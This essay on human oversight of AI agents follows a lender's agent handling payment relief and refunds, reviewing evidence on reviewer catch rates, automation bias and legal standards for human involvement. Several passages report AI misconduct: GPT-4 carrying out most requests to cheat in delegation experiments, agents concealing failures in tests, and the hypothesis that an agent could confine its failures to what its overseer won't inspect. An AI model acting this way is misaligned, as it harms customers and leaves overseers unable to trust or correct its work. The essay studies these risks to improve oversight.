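The argument is also stronger against some private firms than Huq's focus on the state might suggest. A borrower who is already behind on a loan usually can't switch lenders, so the lender has a kind of power over them that a shop does not have over its customers, who can go elsewhere if they dislike its chatbot.

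Respecting people requires letting them appeal to a human, and it matters less who makes the first decision. In *The Right to Contest AI*, Kaminski and Urban (2021) argue for an individual right to such an appeal, modelled on due process, in addition to rules that govern AI systems as a whole. The appeal must be heard before the damage is permanent, so a lender that lets its agent refuse relief should suspend late fees and debt collection until it has decided the appeal.

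### Cases that do not fit

Two borrowers have the same income, the same spending and three missed payments. One has been falling further into debt for years, while the other paid for her father's funeral and will be paying on time again by spring. Any rule or model based only on their account data has to treat them alike, although they differ in a way that should matter. The lender could add funerals to its criteria, but the next borrower will have a different reason that isn't on the list.

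The argument from exceptions generalises from such cases to the principle that people deserve a decision on the merits of their own case, known as individual justice. Rules and past data group people by shared features. Deciding whether a difference not covered by the rules or data matters takes judgement about the individual, which only humans can exercise.

*On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness* (Binns, 2019) explains why better fairness measures do not solve the problem. One such measure requires a model to treat similar people similarly, but the model still generalises about everyone with the same features. *Human Judgment in algorithmic loops* (Binns, 2022) concludes that only human judgement can meaningfully serve individual justice. *Proceed with Caution* (Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach) similarly argues that in societies with deep structural injustice, algorithms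 left to themselves cannot meet a necessary condition of fair procedure.

The idea that only humans can exercise this judgement has become harder to defend. An agent can read about the funeral in the borrower's message even if nobody anticipated it. People also generalise, as when an experienced employee believes the funeral story partly because similar stories have turned out to be true. The claim that someone has to look for exceptions is safer than the claim that software never could.

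Giving people discretion also has drawbacks, and Huq collects evidence of them from criminal justice. In 2005, the US Supreme Court made the federal sentencing guidelines advisory, which gave judges more freedom to fit the sentence to the defendant. One study found that differences between judges then doubled, so that a defendant assigned to a harsh judge might serve six months longer. Some studies found that racial disparities also grew. Two other studies found that probation officers made predictions less accurate when they overrode risk assessment tools. Another study estimated that if a model replaced judges in deciding which people accused of domestic violence to release, the share who offended again could fall from 20% to 10%.

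Solove and Matsumi (2023), in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, reply that such comparisons leave out the emotional and moral considerations in deciding about people. This is a good reply to the studies of probation officers, which measured how well people predicted reoffending. Deciding on payment relief is only partly a prediction, because the lender has to estimate what the borrower can afford, where the evidence favours the agent, and judge how much patience it owes someone in their situation. But the reply doesn't help with sentencing, which is plainly a moral judgement and where more discretion went along with more unequal treatment. Huq himself notes that whether a disparity is unjustified depends on the purpose of punishment, though the racial disparities between similar defendants are much harder to excuse.

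A firm that relies on its staff to recognise exceptions should therefore have them record their reasons, and should compare how different employees treat similar borrowers. It should also monitor which borrowers reach a person. Binns warns that uneven use of human judgement can itself create inequalities, for instance if only articulate borrowers get past the agent.

This argument supports prior approval for some cases. The agent would handle ordinary requests and pass unusual ones to an employee before deciding. If the lender picked out the unusual requests by how close the agent's score is to the cut-off, an approach Huq considers for appeals, it would miss many of the cases that matter. For example, a borrower who starts a new job next week may look like someone with no income and score far below the cut-off. The lender could instead ask every borrower whether their file leaves out anything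 important, and have an employee read the answers that don't fit its criteria.

### Better machines instead of a right to a human

Huq's hardest case is Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman whose story he takes from the data scientist Cathy O'Neil. She could not get federal housing assistance because an automated background check had wrongly flagged her. The mistake came to light only when one conscientious person looked into it. Her case seems to show that everyone should have a right to a human decision.

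Huq disagrees, because such a right also affects other people's cases. Some people whom the system correctly refused will appeal too, and a reviewer can't reliably tell them from people who were wrongly refused, like Catherine Taylor. He expects wealth, knowledge and social class to be better predictors of who appeals than the strength of their case. Each undeserved success does harm, for example by taking a benefit that a needier person could have had. He adds that where the rules fix exactly which facts count, raising other facts cannot change the outcome. And if bad data caused the error, correcting one case may leave the fault in place for the next applicant, and may even delay its repair. Huq would rather give people a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision", from a system that does not rely on flawed training data and meets common industry standards.

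How much this matters for a firm depends on how much harm each kind of error does. Suppose wrongly refusing payment relief costs a borrower £2,000, while granting unneeded relief costs the lender £150. Leaving aside staff time, appeals do more good than harm even if 13 borrowers who don't need relief win it for every wrongly refused borrower who does. The balance could be very different in bail decisions, where a mistaken release may lead to a violent crime.

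Huq is most persuasive on the need to repair systems, but firms can do that and hear appeals too. He accepts that individual reviews can help reveal wider faults. A lender could look for patterns in its successful appeals and use them to correct the agent, while helping the borrowers who appeal in the meantime.

Huq also limits his own argument. He writes that machines are not suitable for decisions with an ethical or normative component, now or in the foreseeable future. Payment relief has such a component, since British lenders owe struggling borrowers forbearance. His critique therefore leaves more room for a person in this task than his title suggests. But the limit rests on what machines could do in 2020. As agents get better at reasoning about what people owe one another, this limit may stop being a reason to involve a human. Answerability would remain a reason however capable agents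 become, because it depends on who can be held to account.

In *The Right to a Human Decision*, Adam-Prassl (2026) also rejects the idea that a human in the loop is enough. He considers justifications for the European right, from accuracy to individual dignity, and concludes that it has failed on all of them. He instead proposes legal mechanisms that strengthen people's agency. For a borrower, that could mean seeing and correcting the facts the agent relied on, which may help more than a second opinion from an employee who has the same incorrect file.

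### Moral distance

The last argument is that delegating to an agent can make people more willing to cheat. Most people are reluctant to cheat, partly because they would have to think of themselves as cheats. They are less reluctant when they can get the same result by giving someone else a vague order, but an employee may refuse it. An agent that accepts vague orders and rarely refuses removes both restraints. A firm could then do things to its customers that nobody working there would have been willing to do in person.

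*Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) tested this in 13 experiments. In one, 597 participants watched ten rolls of a die in private and earned a cent for every point they reported, so they could earn more by reporting higher numbers than they saw. One group reported the results themselves. The other groups had a machine report for them, and each group instructed it in a different way.

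| How participants reported the rolls | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Themselves | About 95% |
| By telling the machine what to report for each result | About 75% |
| By choosing example data to train the machine | About 50% |
| By setting a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

A second experiment, in which 801 participants could choose whether to delegate, gave very similar results. Participants with the dial could ask for cheating without having to say so explicitly.

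Köbis and colleagues then had 390 people write instructions in ordinary language for both a human and a machine. About a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, and people did not clearly ask for more of it from machines than from humans. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior* reports that human agents carried out 42% of the requests for full cheating, even though they could earn a bonus by complying, while the AI model GPT-4 carried out 93%. In a second game, participants declared earnings on which they owed a 35% tax to the Red Cross. Humans complied with 26% of the requests to cheat fully, and GPT-4 with 61%. In this game, people did ask for slightly more cheating from machines, intending them to declare 82.9% of the income, compared with 85.0% for human agents.

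These results support the argument only in part. The experiments had no human counterpart to the dial, so they can't show that a vague profit goal is more corrupting when given to a machine than when given to staff. Managers have long set careless sales targets for staff. The models, which also included GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3, are now old, and current ones may refuse more often. But the finding that people cheat more when they can set a goal and leave the details to a machine does not depend on the model.

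Delegation can also make people behave better. *Delegation to autonomous agents promotes cooperation in collective-risk dilemmas* (2021) studied a game in which a group must contribute enough to a common fund to avoid a shared loss. Participants tended to choose agents that benefited the group, and cooperation increased. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026), a review, finds that delegating to AI encourages helpful behaviour under some conditions and dishonesty under others. This may be because picking a cooperative agent commits a person to a known strategy, while turning a dial towards profit leaves the strategy open. If so, the risk comes from vague instructions, and a firm can reduce it by giving explicit ones.

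A person should therefore check what managers ask the agent to do. The lender could forbid goals such as "keep relief costs down" and require managers to write down which requests the agent should refuse and why. Someone whose bonus does not depend on those costs should approve the instructions before the agent uses them. Explicit prohibitions also help. The most effective safeguard in the experiments was a ban on misreporting the die rolls, added to the end of the participant's instructions. A general reminder about fairness and integrity had only a negligible to moderate effect, according to Scientific American.

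Staff who read a sample of refusals add another safeguard because they can object to what they see. This safeguard is imperfect, since the human agents still carried out 42% of the requests to cheat fully on the die rolls. An employee who depends on the manager for a job may find it harder to object than a participant who risked only a small bonus.

### A refusal of relief and a £10 refund

All four arguments apply when the lender's agent refuses payment relief to a borrower who has lost a job. They support putting a manager in charge of the agent, allowing the borrower to appeal, checking the agent's instructions and having a person decide unusual cases. Whether an employee should also read every refusal depends on how well the agent recognises unusual cases.

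The lender can test this by working out what it would cost to find each exception the agent misses. Suppose the agent is about to refuse 1,000 requests a month, of which 50 are unusual, and it passes 40 of those to staff, leaving 10 among the other 960. Reading all 960 at ten minutes each would take an employee 160 hours, or 16 hours for each exception found. At £25 an hour, each exception would cost £400 to find, assuming the employee recognises them all. This would be reasonable if a wrongful refusal cost the borrower £2,000. If the agent missed only one exception a month, finding it would cost about £4,000, and the lender could do more for borrowers by spending the money on appeals. The calculation covers only refusals, so it doesn't give the lender a reason to have someone read every grant of relief.

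Most of the arguments for a human decision are much weaker for a £10 refund. Somebody should answer for the lender's refund policy, but not personally for each refund. A borrower who has to argue with software about £10 may be annoyed, but their life is not at stake. A 15-minute hearing would cost the lender £6.25 in staff time, and it could often pay the refund for little more. Exceptions also matter less, because the fee schedule usually settles whether a charge was allowed. But if the agent refuses by accusing the borrower of lying, for example about having called to cancel a service, the borrower has a much better claim to be heard by a person, because their honesty is in dispute as well as the £10.

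Moral distance matters just as much for small sums. A manager who would never tell staff to reject valid claims might still give the agent a target of cutting refunds by 30%. If the agent met that target by wrongly refusing 10,000 refunds of £10, the lender would keep £100,000 of its customers' money. Few customers would appeal over £10, so the lender would have to find the problem by checking the agent's instructions and reading a sample of its refusals.

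## Whether human review works

Legal duties, ethical reasons and the risk of harm can each justify having a person review an AI agent's work, but only if the review improves outcomes. A reviewer may miss some of the agent's errors, and the share they detect and correct is called the catch rate. A reviewer may also change a correct output, which is called a wrongful override. If the lender's agent wrongly refuses payment relief to 20 borrowers and an employee corrects 8 of those refusals, the catch rate is 40%. But if the employee also refuses relief to 10 borrowers whom the agent had rightly approved, 22 borrowers end up with a wrong decision instead of 20.

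An approval log alone is not enough to calculate either number, because someone must first establish the right answers. Regulators and courts have therefore mostly looked at whether the reviewer was in a position to change anything, which is easier to observe.

### Real involvement and token review

European data protection authorities set the standard for human review in guidelines from 2018. A firm can't escape Article 22 of the GDPR by employing someone who routinely applies the software's result. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. In April 2019, the ICO summed up the European and British guidance and added that reviewers must weigh up and interpret a recommendation. Much the same standard applies to a person who reconsiders an automated decision on request. This person must have the "authority and capability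 to change the decision", according to the European guidance quoted by the ICO.

A review is token if the reviewer lacks the authority, knowledge, information or time to change the outcome, or never changes it. At the lender, an employee who needs a manager's permission to reverse a refusal lacks authority. One who has never learned the forbearance rules lacks knowledge, and one who sees only the agent's two-line summary lacks information. The European guidelines set no minimum time per case, but a reviewer needs enough time to read the file. An employee who has to review 400 refusals in a seven-hour shift has 63 seconds for each, too little to read a borrower's bank statements.

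The Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied the standard on 4 April 2023, in cases brought by drivers against the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. Uber had deactivated several drivers' accounts on suspicion of fraud. It argued that specialists in its risk team had examined the cases, and a lower court had accepted this in 2021. The appeal court disagreed, finding that Uber had not shown that its staff's involvement was much more than symbolic. Nobody had spoken personally with these drivers, and Uber had not explained the staff's qualifications or knowledge. In the Ola case, the court found that the company's fraud scores and earnings profiles also involved automated decision-making, and that drivers could demand information about it.

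The Uber ruling suggests that if the lender wanted to claim that its employees decide on payment relief, it should be able to show who they are, what training they had, what they looked at and whether they spoke to the borrower. The sums at stake can be large. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) links an €825 million fine against Uber to Article 22.

In Britain, the ICO asks whether a person can really influence a decision before it takes effect and has the authority, discretion and competence to change it. The details are not yet final, since the ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) is a draft from 31 March, and in mid-November its *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still described guidance on the subject as forthcoming. But firms have little reason to wait, because the ICO's older guidance, *What does the UK GDPR say about automated decision-making and profiling?*,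 already required active involvement and discretion to change the decision. In a draft impact assessment from May, the ICO (2026) reports evidence that organisations apply the idea of human involvement inconsistently.

California's regulations on automated decisions contain the most precise definition. A human is involved only if the reviewer:

- knows how to interpret and use the technology's output;
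- reviews and analyses that output and any other relevant information;
- has the authority to make or change the decision on the basis of that analysis.

If the reviewer does all of this, the rules on automated decisions don't apply. Real human involvement likewise takes a decision outside Article 22 and its British successor. A firm that mistakes token review for real involvement may therefore also fail to tell customers that they can contest the decision.

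These definitions require that a reviewer be able to change a decision, but they don't require the firm to show that the changes are improvements. A firm also can't tell from its approval rate alone whether reviewers are catching errors. Suppose an employee approves 1,000 of the agent's decisions in a row. If the agent is wrong once in 100 decisions on average, the chance that all 1,000 were right is about 1 in 23,000, so the employee is almost certainly missing errors. If the agent is wrong once in 1,000, the chance is 37%, and the employee may be doing the job perfectly.

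### Professionals with a discriminatory AI

The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, tested whether experienced staff correct an AI that discriminates. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues first recruited 528 members of the public in Italy and Germany to serve as the job and loan applicants. These people added up numbers for five minutes and played a game in which they could repay borrowed money or keep it. Their results showed which applicants were good choices.

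The researchers then trained models to predict those results. The "generic" models used gender and nationality along with age, education, income and an interview score, and they strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The "fair" models left out gender and nationality.

In the summer of 2023, 1,411 professionals in human resources and banking each looked at 12 pairs of applicants and chose one from each pair. About a third worked without AI, a third with a fair AI and a third with a generic one. Those with an AI saw how it had graded each characteristic, and the researchers told them in advance whether relying on it might lead them to discriminate. Participants earned more money the better their chosen applicant had performed.

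The professionals were as likely to follow the generic AI, which was discriminatory, as the fair one. Without AI, they favoured women over otherwise similar men. With the fair AI they no longer did, and with the generic AI they discriminated against women. The generic AI also led them to discriminate against Italians, while the fair AI did not reduce bias by nationality.

Participants did not defer much to the AI, although this result looks like automation bias. Even when the AI's overall grades for two applicants were two points apart, they chose the better-graded one only about 55% of the time. Most of them would have earned significantly more by always following either AI. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore conclude that the problem was algorithm aversion, a reluctance to follow software. Participants overrode the fair AI partly to suit their own preferences, and they followed the generic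 AI more often when it matched those preferences. A reviewer can evidently reject much of an AI's useful advice and still be influenced by its biases.

The researchers did not tell participants to correct discrimination, and participants had a financial reason not to. The generic models were right about 92% of the time and the fair ones about 85%, though the researchers did not test these figures on a separate set of applicants. So the experiment doesn't show how well people remove bias when that is their job. But reviewers in real firms face similar incentives. In follow-up interviews with 13 of the professionals, participants described their role as representing their employer and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI.

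These professionals would probably have passed the legal tests for real involvement, because they could choose either applicant, most had relevant experience, and they knew how the AI worked and what was wrong with it. The EU Policy Lab (2025), which summarised the study for the Commission, concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination and may perpetuate it.

### People and AI compared with either alone

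Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 106 experiments that measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. People with AI did better than people alone. But on average, the combination did worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by 0.23 standard deviations.

Both comparisons are useful, but for different decisions. An AI usually helped staff who had been working without one, which matters to a firm deciding whether to introduce it. A firm that already has a capable agent needs to know whether adding a human reviewer would improve the results, and that depended on whether people or the AI were better at the task. When people were better, the combination outperformed people alone by about 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI was better, the combination performed about 0.54 standard deviations worse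 than the AI alone.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

A reviewer who is less accurate than the system can make its decisions worse. Suppose the lender's agent decides 95% of relief requests correctly, an employee reading the same files would get 85% right, and their mistakes are independent. They disagree about 18.5% of requests, and the agent is right in 77% of those disagreements. If the employee always insisted on their own answer, accuracy would fall from 95% to 85%. To improve on the agent, the employee has to recognise which disagreements the agent has got wrong, and people in the hotel experiment were evidently bad at that.

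The averages are out of date, because the experiments were published between January 2020 and June 2023 and few of them involved anything like a modern agent. It now matters more that the results depended on whether the person or the AI was better at the task, since models have improved a great deal while reviewers have not. There are presumably more tasks now where a person who second-guesses the AI makes the results worse on average. In most of these experiments, people also judged a single recommendation, whereas an agent takes a series of actions. Since 2024, researchers have begun to measure how well people supervise such a series.

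### Watching agents at work

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) has the clearest measurement of how often people catch a coding agent's faults. In the study, 36 people each completed six short programming tasks with an agent. The agent's code was correct in a third of the tasks, had a fault that made an automatic check fail in another third, and had a silent fault that the check missed in the rest. Participants had to pass the check before handing in their work, but they knew it covered only basic functionality.

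They fixed 28 of the 71 silent faults, a catch rate of 39%. Hardly anyone skipped checking altogether, so Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far each attempt got:

| Stage | Tasks with a silent fault (of 71) |
|---|---|
| Did some checking beyond the compulsory test | 65 |
| Checked something relevant to the task's requirements | 40 |
| Produced evidence that revealed the fault | 35 |
| Recognised the fault | 30 |
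| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more faults in other ways. The biggest loss came early, when people checked things that could not have revealed the problem. In one task, the program had to keep a running total of a customer's charges, but the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example would not expose this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero. Reading only the agent's letter to a borrower has the same weakness as rerunning the example.

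The participants had little idea when they had failed. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they missed the fault, they rated their confidence that the work met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. The time they spent was a better sign of success, averaging 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the fault and 5.8 minutes where they didn't. Beginners in the programming language fixed 17% of the silent faults, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%, but experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

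The 39% catch rate doesn't predict how well a lender's staff would do, because it ranged from 8% to 75% depending on the task, and some participants admitted they would have checked more carefully if anything had been at stake. More generally, a reviewer's confidence is not a substitute for testing their work.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*, tested four strategies for supervising agents that operate a computer on a person's behalf. The strategies differed in how people delegated the work and how closely they stayed engaged. Among 48 participants overseeing agents on live websites, the choice of strategy had a more reliable effect on how often they encountered a problematic action than on whether they could correct one they had seen. Plan-based strategies were associated with fewer problematic actions, but they did not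 improve participants' interventions to the same degree.

So the benefit came mostly from preventing bad actions and much less from catching them. Chen and colleagues also found that people intervened more successfully when they could recognise that a risky moment called for their judgement. More human involvement alone did not achieve this. That would be a reason for the lender to have the agent flag moments such as a borrower mentioning an illness, instead of having an employee watch every step for them.

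Plans can mislead reviewers too. *Waypoint* (2026) describes HULA, a coding system in which engineers must approve the agent's plan before it writes anything. They approved 82% of the plans. The plans may have been good, or the engineers may have barely read them, and *Waypoint* cautions that approval does not show how carefully anyone reviewed a plan. It cites earlier research which found that reviewing a plausible plan in advance can increase misplaced trust. For example, a plan to "verify income, apply the relief criteria and notify the borrower" will look sensible even if the agent later misreads the income.

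Dhanorkar and Passi (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers and found that they did much of their oversight before the agent acted, by restricting what it could do and working out the plan with it. They also watched it run and reviewed the result. Interviews can't show which of these methods works best, but the developers' habits fit Chen's result that prevention is more reliable than correction. As Mitchell and colleagues note, the developers also treated an agent's plan as a faithful guide to what it would do, a shortcut that looks riskier.

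### Automation bias, approval fatigue and loss of skill

Three mechanisms could explain why competent people miss errors. Automation bias often arises because people see the machine's output before they have formed their own view. Approval fatigue often arises because they have to confirm one action after another. Loss of skill develops more slowly, as people who no longer do the work become less able to judge it. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge warned of this in 1983, calling it an irony of automation that a reliable system leaves its operator least prepared when it fails.

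Mitchell and colleagues bring the three together in the claim that "oversight degrades the overseer". Theirs is a position paper with no new experiment, and the evidence behind its claims varies:

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| People accept wrong output from software | Measured in other researchers' experiments, many of them on older kinds of system |
| People stop paying attention to repeated approval requests | Largely accounts by people who use agents |
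| Long use of AI weakens the skills that oversight needs | Measured in part, among people using AI for other work |
| Poor oversight feeds back into training and produces agents that are harder to oversee | Argument |

Automation bias has the strongest evidence behind it. The EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) cites an experiment in which 27 radiologists assessed 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI. Their accuracy fell significantly when the suggestion was wrong, whatever their level of experience. By contrast, the professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment relied on the AI too little. How much people defer seems to depend on the task and on whether the output agrees with what they already think, so a firm can't assume it knows which way its reviewers will err.

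The evidence for loss of skill is more indirect. Mitchell and colleagues cite early findings that people who wrote essays with a language model showed less brain connectivity. These findings do not establish that an employee who approves refunds for a year becomes worse at spotting a wrong one. A study would have to test the same reviewers repeatedly and compare them with a group that kept handling refunds unaided.

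The feedback loop is a hypothesis. Developers might create it by accident if they treat users' approval as a sign of good work and train on it, because tired users will reward agents for confident summaries that are easy to skim. Mitchell and colleagues add that an agent that could predict what its overseer won't inspect might confine its failures to those areas. Tests have shown agents concealing failures, but the idea that agents would learn their reviewers' habits is still conjecture.

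In reply to the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines, Mitchell and colleagues argue that authorising an agent's actions is a heavier task than judging search results. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, frequent users of agents caught neither more faults than others, which would have suggested that people adapt, nor fewer, which would have suggested that agents erode their skills. However, a modest effect would be hard to see among 36 people.

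The remedy depends on which mechanism is at work. To counter automation bias, a firm can have reviewers record their own decision before they see the agent's, though this takes more staff time because the employee has to work through the whole case. The remedy for approval fatigue is fewer requests and regular breaks, and the remedy for loss of skill is practice without the agent. An employee who drafts every decision unaided may keep their skills but still become too tired to read later cases properly.

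Mitchell and colleagues suggest testing human review by planting known errors in the agent's output and counting how many the reviewer catches. A lender could add ten wrong refunds a month to the review queue, provided it stopped them from reaching customers. But this is a form of workplace surveillance, and a reviewer who learns what planted errors look like may look for those and neglect other errors.

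Testing reviewers with planted errors also requires an agreed right answer. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) notes that human oversight under the Act covers fundamental rights as well as accuracy, and that a system's provider and deployer may understand fairness differently. Without a settled answer, it is hard to prove that a reviewer was biased towards the machine, and the paper considers expert testimony the only workable method for now. A lender can check the fee schedule to see whether a £12 fee was allowed, but has no equivalent reference for how much patience it owes a borrower with depression. Planted errors in cases like the borrower's would therefore have to be obvious, such as a refusal that overlooked a medical letter.

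### Oversight as cover for a bad system

Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, argues that ineffective review can do more harm than no review. He examined 41 policies that call for people to oversee government algorithms and found two flaws: people mostly cannot perform the functions the policies assign to them, and by assuming that they can, the policies legitimise the use of faulty or controversial algorithms. Officials can answer any doubt about a system by pointing to the person who makes the final decision. That person is also easy to blame when something goes wrong, like the reactor operators in Elish's account of moral crumple zones.

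Green would therefore reverse the burden of proof. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm for the decision at all, and then produce evidence that its proposed oversight works. The public could review both before the agency went ahead.

His argument is about government, but it also applies to a borrower in arrears, who can't easily switch lenders. Firms will also recognise the temptation he describes. Suppose the lender's agent wrongly refuses 8% of relief requests in tests, and a manager proposes to launch it anyway but require an employee to approve each refusal. If the employee catches 40% of the errors, about 4.8% of requests still end in a wrongful refusal. The manager has made a poor agent look safe, so the firm has less reason to fix it.

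A strict version of Green's rule could do harm, though. If the lender's staff wrongly refuse 10% of requests without the agent, then 4.8% is an improvement, and waiting for perfect evidence would leave more borrowers with wrong decisions. The lender should compare the agent and its reviewer with the current process, which requires the measurements that Green wants.

The EDPS, the authority that supervises how EU institutions handle personal data, builds on Green's work. It lists twelve assumptions about human oversight that it considers flawed and illustrates each with a case. Several bear directly on firms that use agents:

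| Flawed assumption | Case |
|---|---|
| The system will hand unusual cases to a person | Babylon Health's symptom checker in Britain missed signs of serious conditions such as heart attacks |
| If a person makes the final decision, the decision is not automated | Police in Durham, England, often followed a tool that scored suspects' risk of reoffending |
| Reviewers have suitable means to override | Staff at Polish job centres could change how an algorithm classified the unemployed, but had heavy workloads and little guidance, and some managers discouraged changes |
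| Explanations improve oversight | Among 220 clinicians choosing antidepressants, simple explanations of wrong recommendations went with worse choices |
| Oversight can make up for a system's defects | IBM's Watson for Oncology recommended unsafe cancer treatments, and many doctors lacked the time or understanding to challenge it |
| Reviewers' intentions fit the role | Australian officials processed automated welfare debts without proper review, under targets that rewarded volume |

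Having the agent give its reasons may not fix oversight as some firms hope, because a short, readable reason makes a decision easier to accept whether or not it is right. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment saw explanations for every grade, and their choices still moved towards the AI's bias.

The EDPS chose these cases to illustrate failure, so they show that the assumptions can be false, but not how often they are. Some also have little to do with reviewers. For example, Babylon's tool gave advice directly to patients, and better testing would have been the obvious remedy.

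The Australian scheme, known as Robodebt, is the most instructive because officials had the power and enough understanding to stop a wrong debt notice, but little reason to do so. The EDPS, drawing on other researchers, lists four conditions for effective oversight: the means to intervene, access to the relevant information, the freedom to override, and intentions that fit the role. The legal tests cover the first three fairly well but barely address the last. A lender could train its reviewers properly and give them full authority, then undermine their oversight with a target of 60 approvals an hour.

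### Where reviewers add value

The best-supported reason to expect a reviewer to help is that they know something the agent doesn't. In the earlier example, the employee and the agent read the same file, and the agent was right in most of their disagreements. If the employee phones the borrower and learns about a job that starts next week, that record is a poor guide to who is right, because the agent never had that fact. Documents that arrive late may also explain some of the refusals that American Medicare insurers reverse on appeal. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) lists a person's context, preferences and expertise as benefits of involving them, apart from any errors they fix.

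Reviewers tend to believe they have this advantage even when nobody has tested it. The professionals Gaudeul and colleagues interviewed thought they could judge an applicant's "soft" qualities and particular situation better than an AI. In the experiment they had no information about either, because they saw the same six characteristics as the generic model. Their belief may be correct, but a firm that relies on it should make sure its reviewers can see or hear the extra information.

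People can also protect themselves well when an agent acts for them. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) tested interfaces that nudge users into choices they would not otherwise make, for instance through default settings or hidden terms. In 14 of 16 tasks, participants were less likely to fall for these tricks when they supervised an agent. However, they had to divide their attention between the agent's written plan and its actions on the screen, and some lost sight of the wider picture. These participants knew what they wanted, whereas an employee who reviews an agent's decision about somebody else's loan would first have to find out what that person wants.

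Human review also depends on the reviewer's skill, which firms control by choosing whom to assign. Vaccaro and colleagues found gains where people were better than the AI, and in the programming experiment advanced participants caught more than three times the share of faults that beginners did. Firms often make review the first job for junior staff because it looks easier than doing the work. On this evidence, it should go to people who could do the work well themselves.

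Feedback may help too. After participants had completed their first three tasks, Dissanayake and colleagues showed them how their solutions had fared. In the second round, participants caught 51% of silent faults, up from 28%. They checked more relevant things and interpreted what they found better, though they did not check more often. Some of the gain may come from practice, because the study had no comparison group without feedback.

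Seeing the agent fail seems to make reviewers more alert only briefly. Participants caught 12 of 24 silent faults that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct piece of work came in between. The second figure comes from six people, so it is weak evidence at most. If the pattern holds, a yearly training day will do little for a reviewer who then sees hundreds of good decisions in a row.

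For the lender, a reviewer looks most useful in payment relief, as long as the job includes talking to the borrower. An employee who only rereads the agent's file would have to judge better than the agent to improve on its decision, which the lender can test by giving both of them past cases. A reviewer can add less on refunds and questions about charges, because the agent can also read the ledger and the fee schedule. For these, a skilled employee who closely examines 20 conversations a day and checks the account behind each one will probably find more problems than a junior colleague who approves 400.

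## Institutional reluctance

A firm shows institutional reluctance when it keeps a person in a process for reasons other than legal duty, ethics or the risk of harm. Suppose a manager at the lender insists that an employee approve every fee refund the agent proposes. If the manager would still insist when no law required it, any borrower could appeal to a person, and a year of results showed the agent making fewer and smaller mistakes than the staff, the approval step reflects institutional reluctance.

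This test is about motives, so it can't show that the approver is useless. Fear may lead a manager to require approval for a task that does need it, and most people have several motives at once. But a manager worried about errors can usually name a result that would reassure them, such as fewer than one wrong refund in 500. A manager who asks for another trial after every good result is probably worried about something else.

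Few managers admit to reluctance, perhaps even to themselves. In a budget meeting, citing compliance is usually more persuasive than admitting a fear of blame. Managers may therefore cite compliance or safety when their actual reasons are habit, distrust after a visible mistake, fear of blame, or a wish to protect jobs or influence.

### Habit

Many approval steps are older than the agents they now check. Say the lender introduced a second signature on refunds in 2009, when staff typed the amounts by hand and a £12 refund occasionally went out as £120. The refund tool now rejects anything above £50, so that mistake can't happen. But the signature is still in the procedures manual, and an auditor checks every year that staff follow the manual, so dropping it would look like a failure of control. After a few years, employees come to believe the signature is a regulatory requirement, although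 the only rule behind it is the lender's own.

Firms are often organised in ways that let such a belief survive. *Trust and Transparency in AI* (McCormack, Huyskes and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 15 professionals in Ireland and the UK whose employers had built AI into their core processes. Ten described departments that worked in isolation, ten wanted clearer lines of responsibility, and five were confused about what the AI Act meant for them. The researchers found their interviewees through professional contacts, so these proportions are weak evidence about firms in general. Still, an operations manager who rarely speaks to the compliance team will tend to assume the stricter rule. Firms can easily correct this by asking whoever cites a rule to produce its text.

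### Distrust after a visible mistake

Algorithm aversion is a reluctance to follow software, which the Joint Research Centre found among professionals. It can start when people see the software make a mistake. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) showed this in five experiments. In one, participants played admissions officers and predicted how well business students had done, using application data such as test scores and work experience. A statistical model made predictions from the same data. Over 15 practice rounds, some participants saw how accurate the model was, some saw how accurate they were, and some saw both. Others skipped the practice. All participants then chose whether the model's predictions or their own would determine a bonus of up to $10.

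The model was more accurate than people every time. People's errors were 15–29% larger in the student task and 90–97% larger in a second task about airline passengers. Yet participants who had seen the model perform were less likely to bet on it than those who had not. Of those who saw both sets of results, 83% saw the model outperform the human, and they were still among the least likely to choose it. Seeing a person's larger errors did not significantly reduce participants' willingness to rely on that person.

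The same could easily happen at the lender. In its first week, the agent pays a refund that the fee schedule doesn't allow, somebody circulates a screenshot, and managers demand human approval for every refund, which they present as a safety measure. But if the lender accepted a 1% error rate before launch, it should have expected about five wrong refunds in the first 500, so one is fewer than expected. The incident would justify a change if it revealed a new kind of error, such as a refund to a stranger's account when the tests had produced only wrong amounts.

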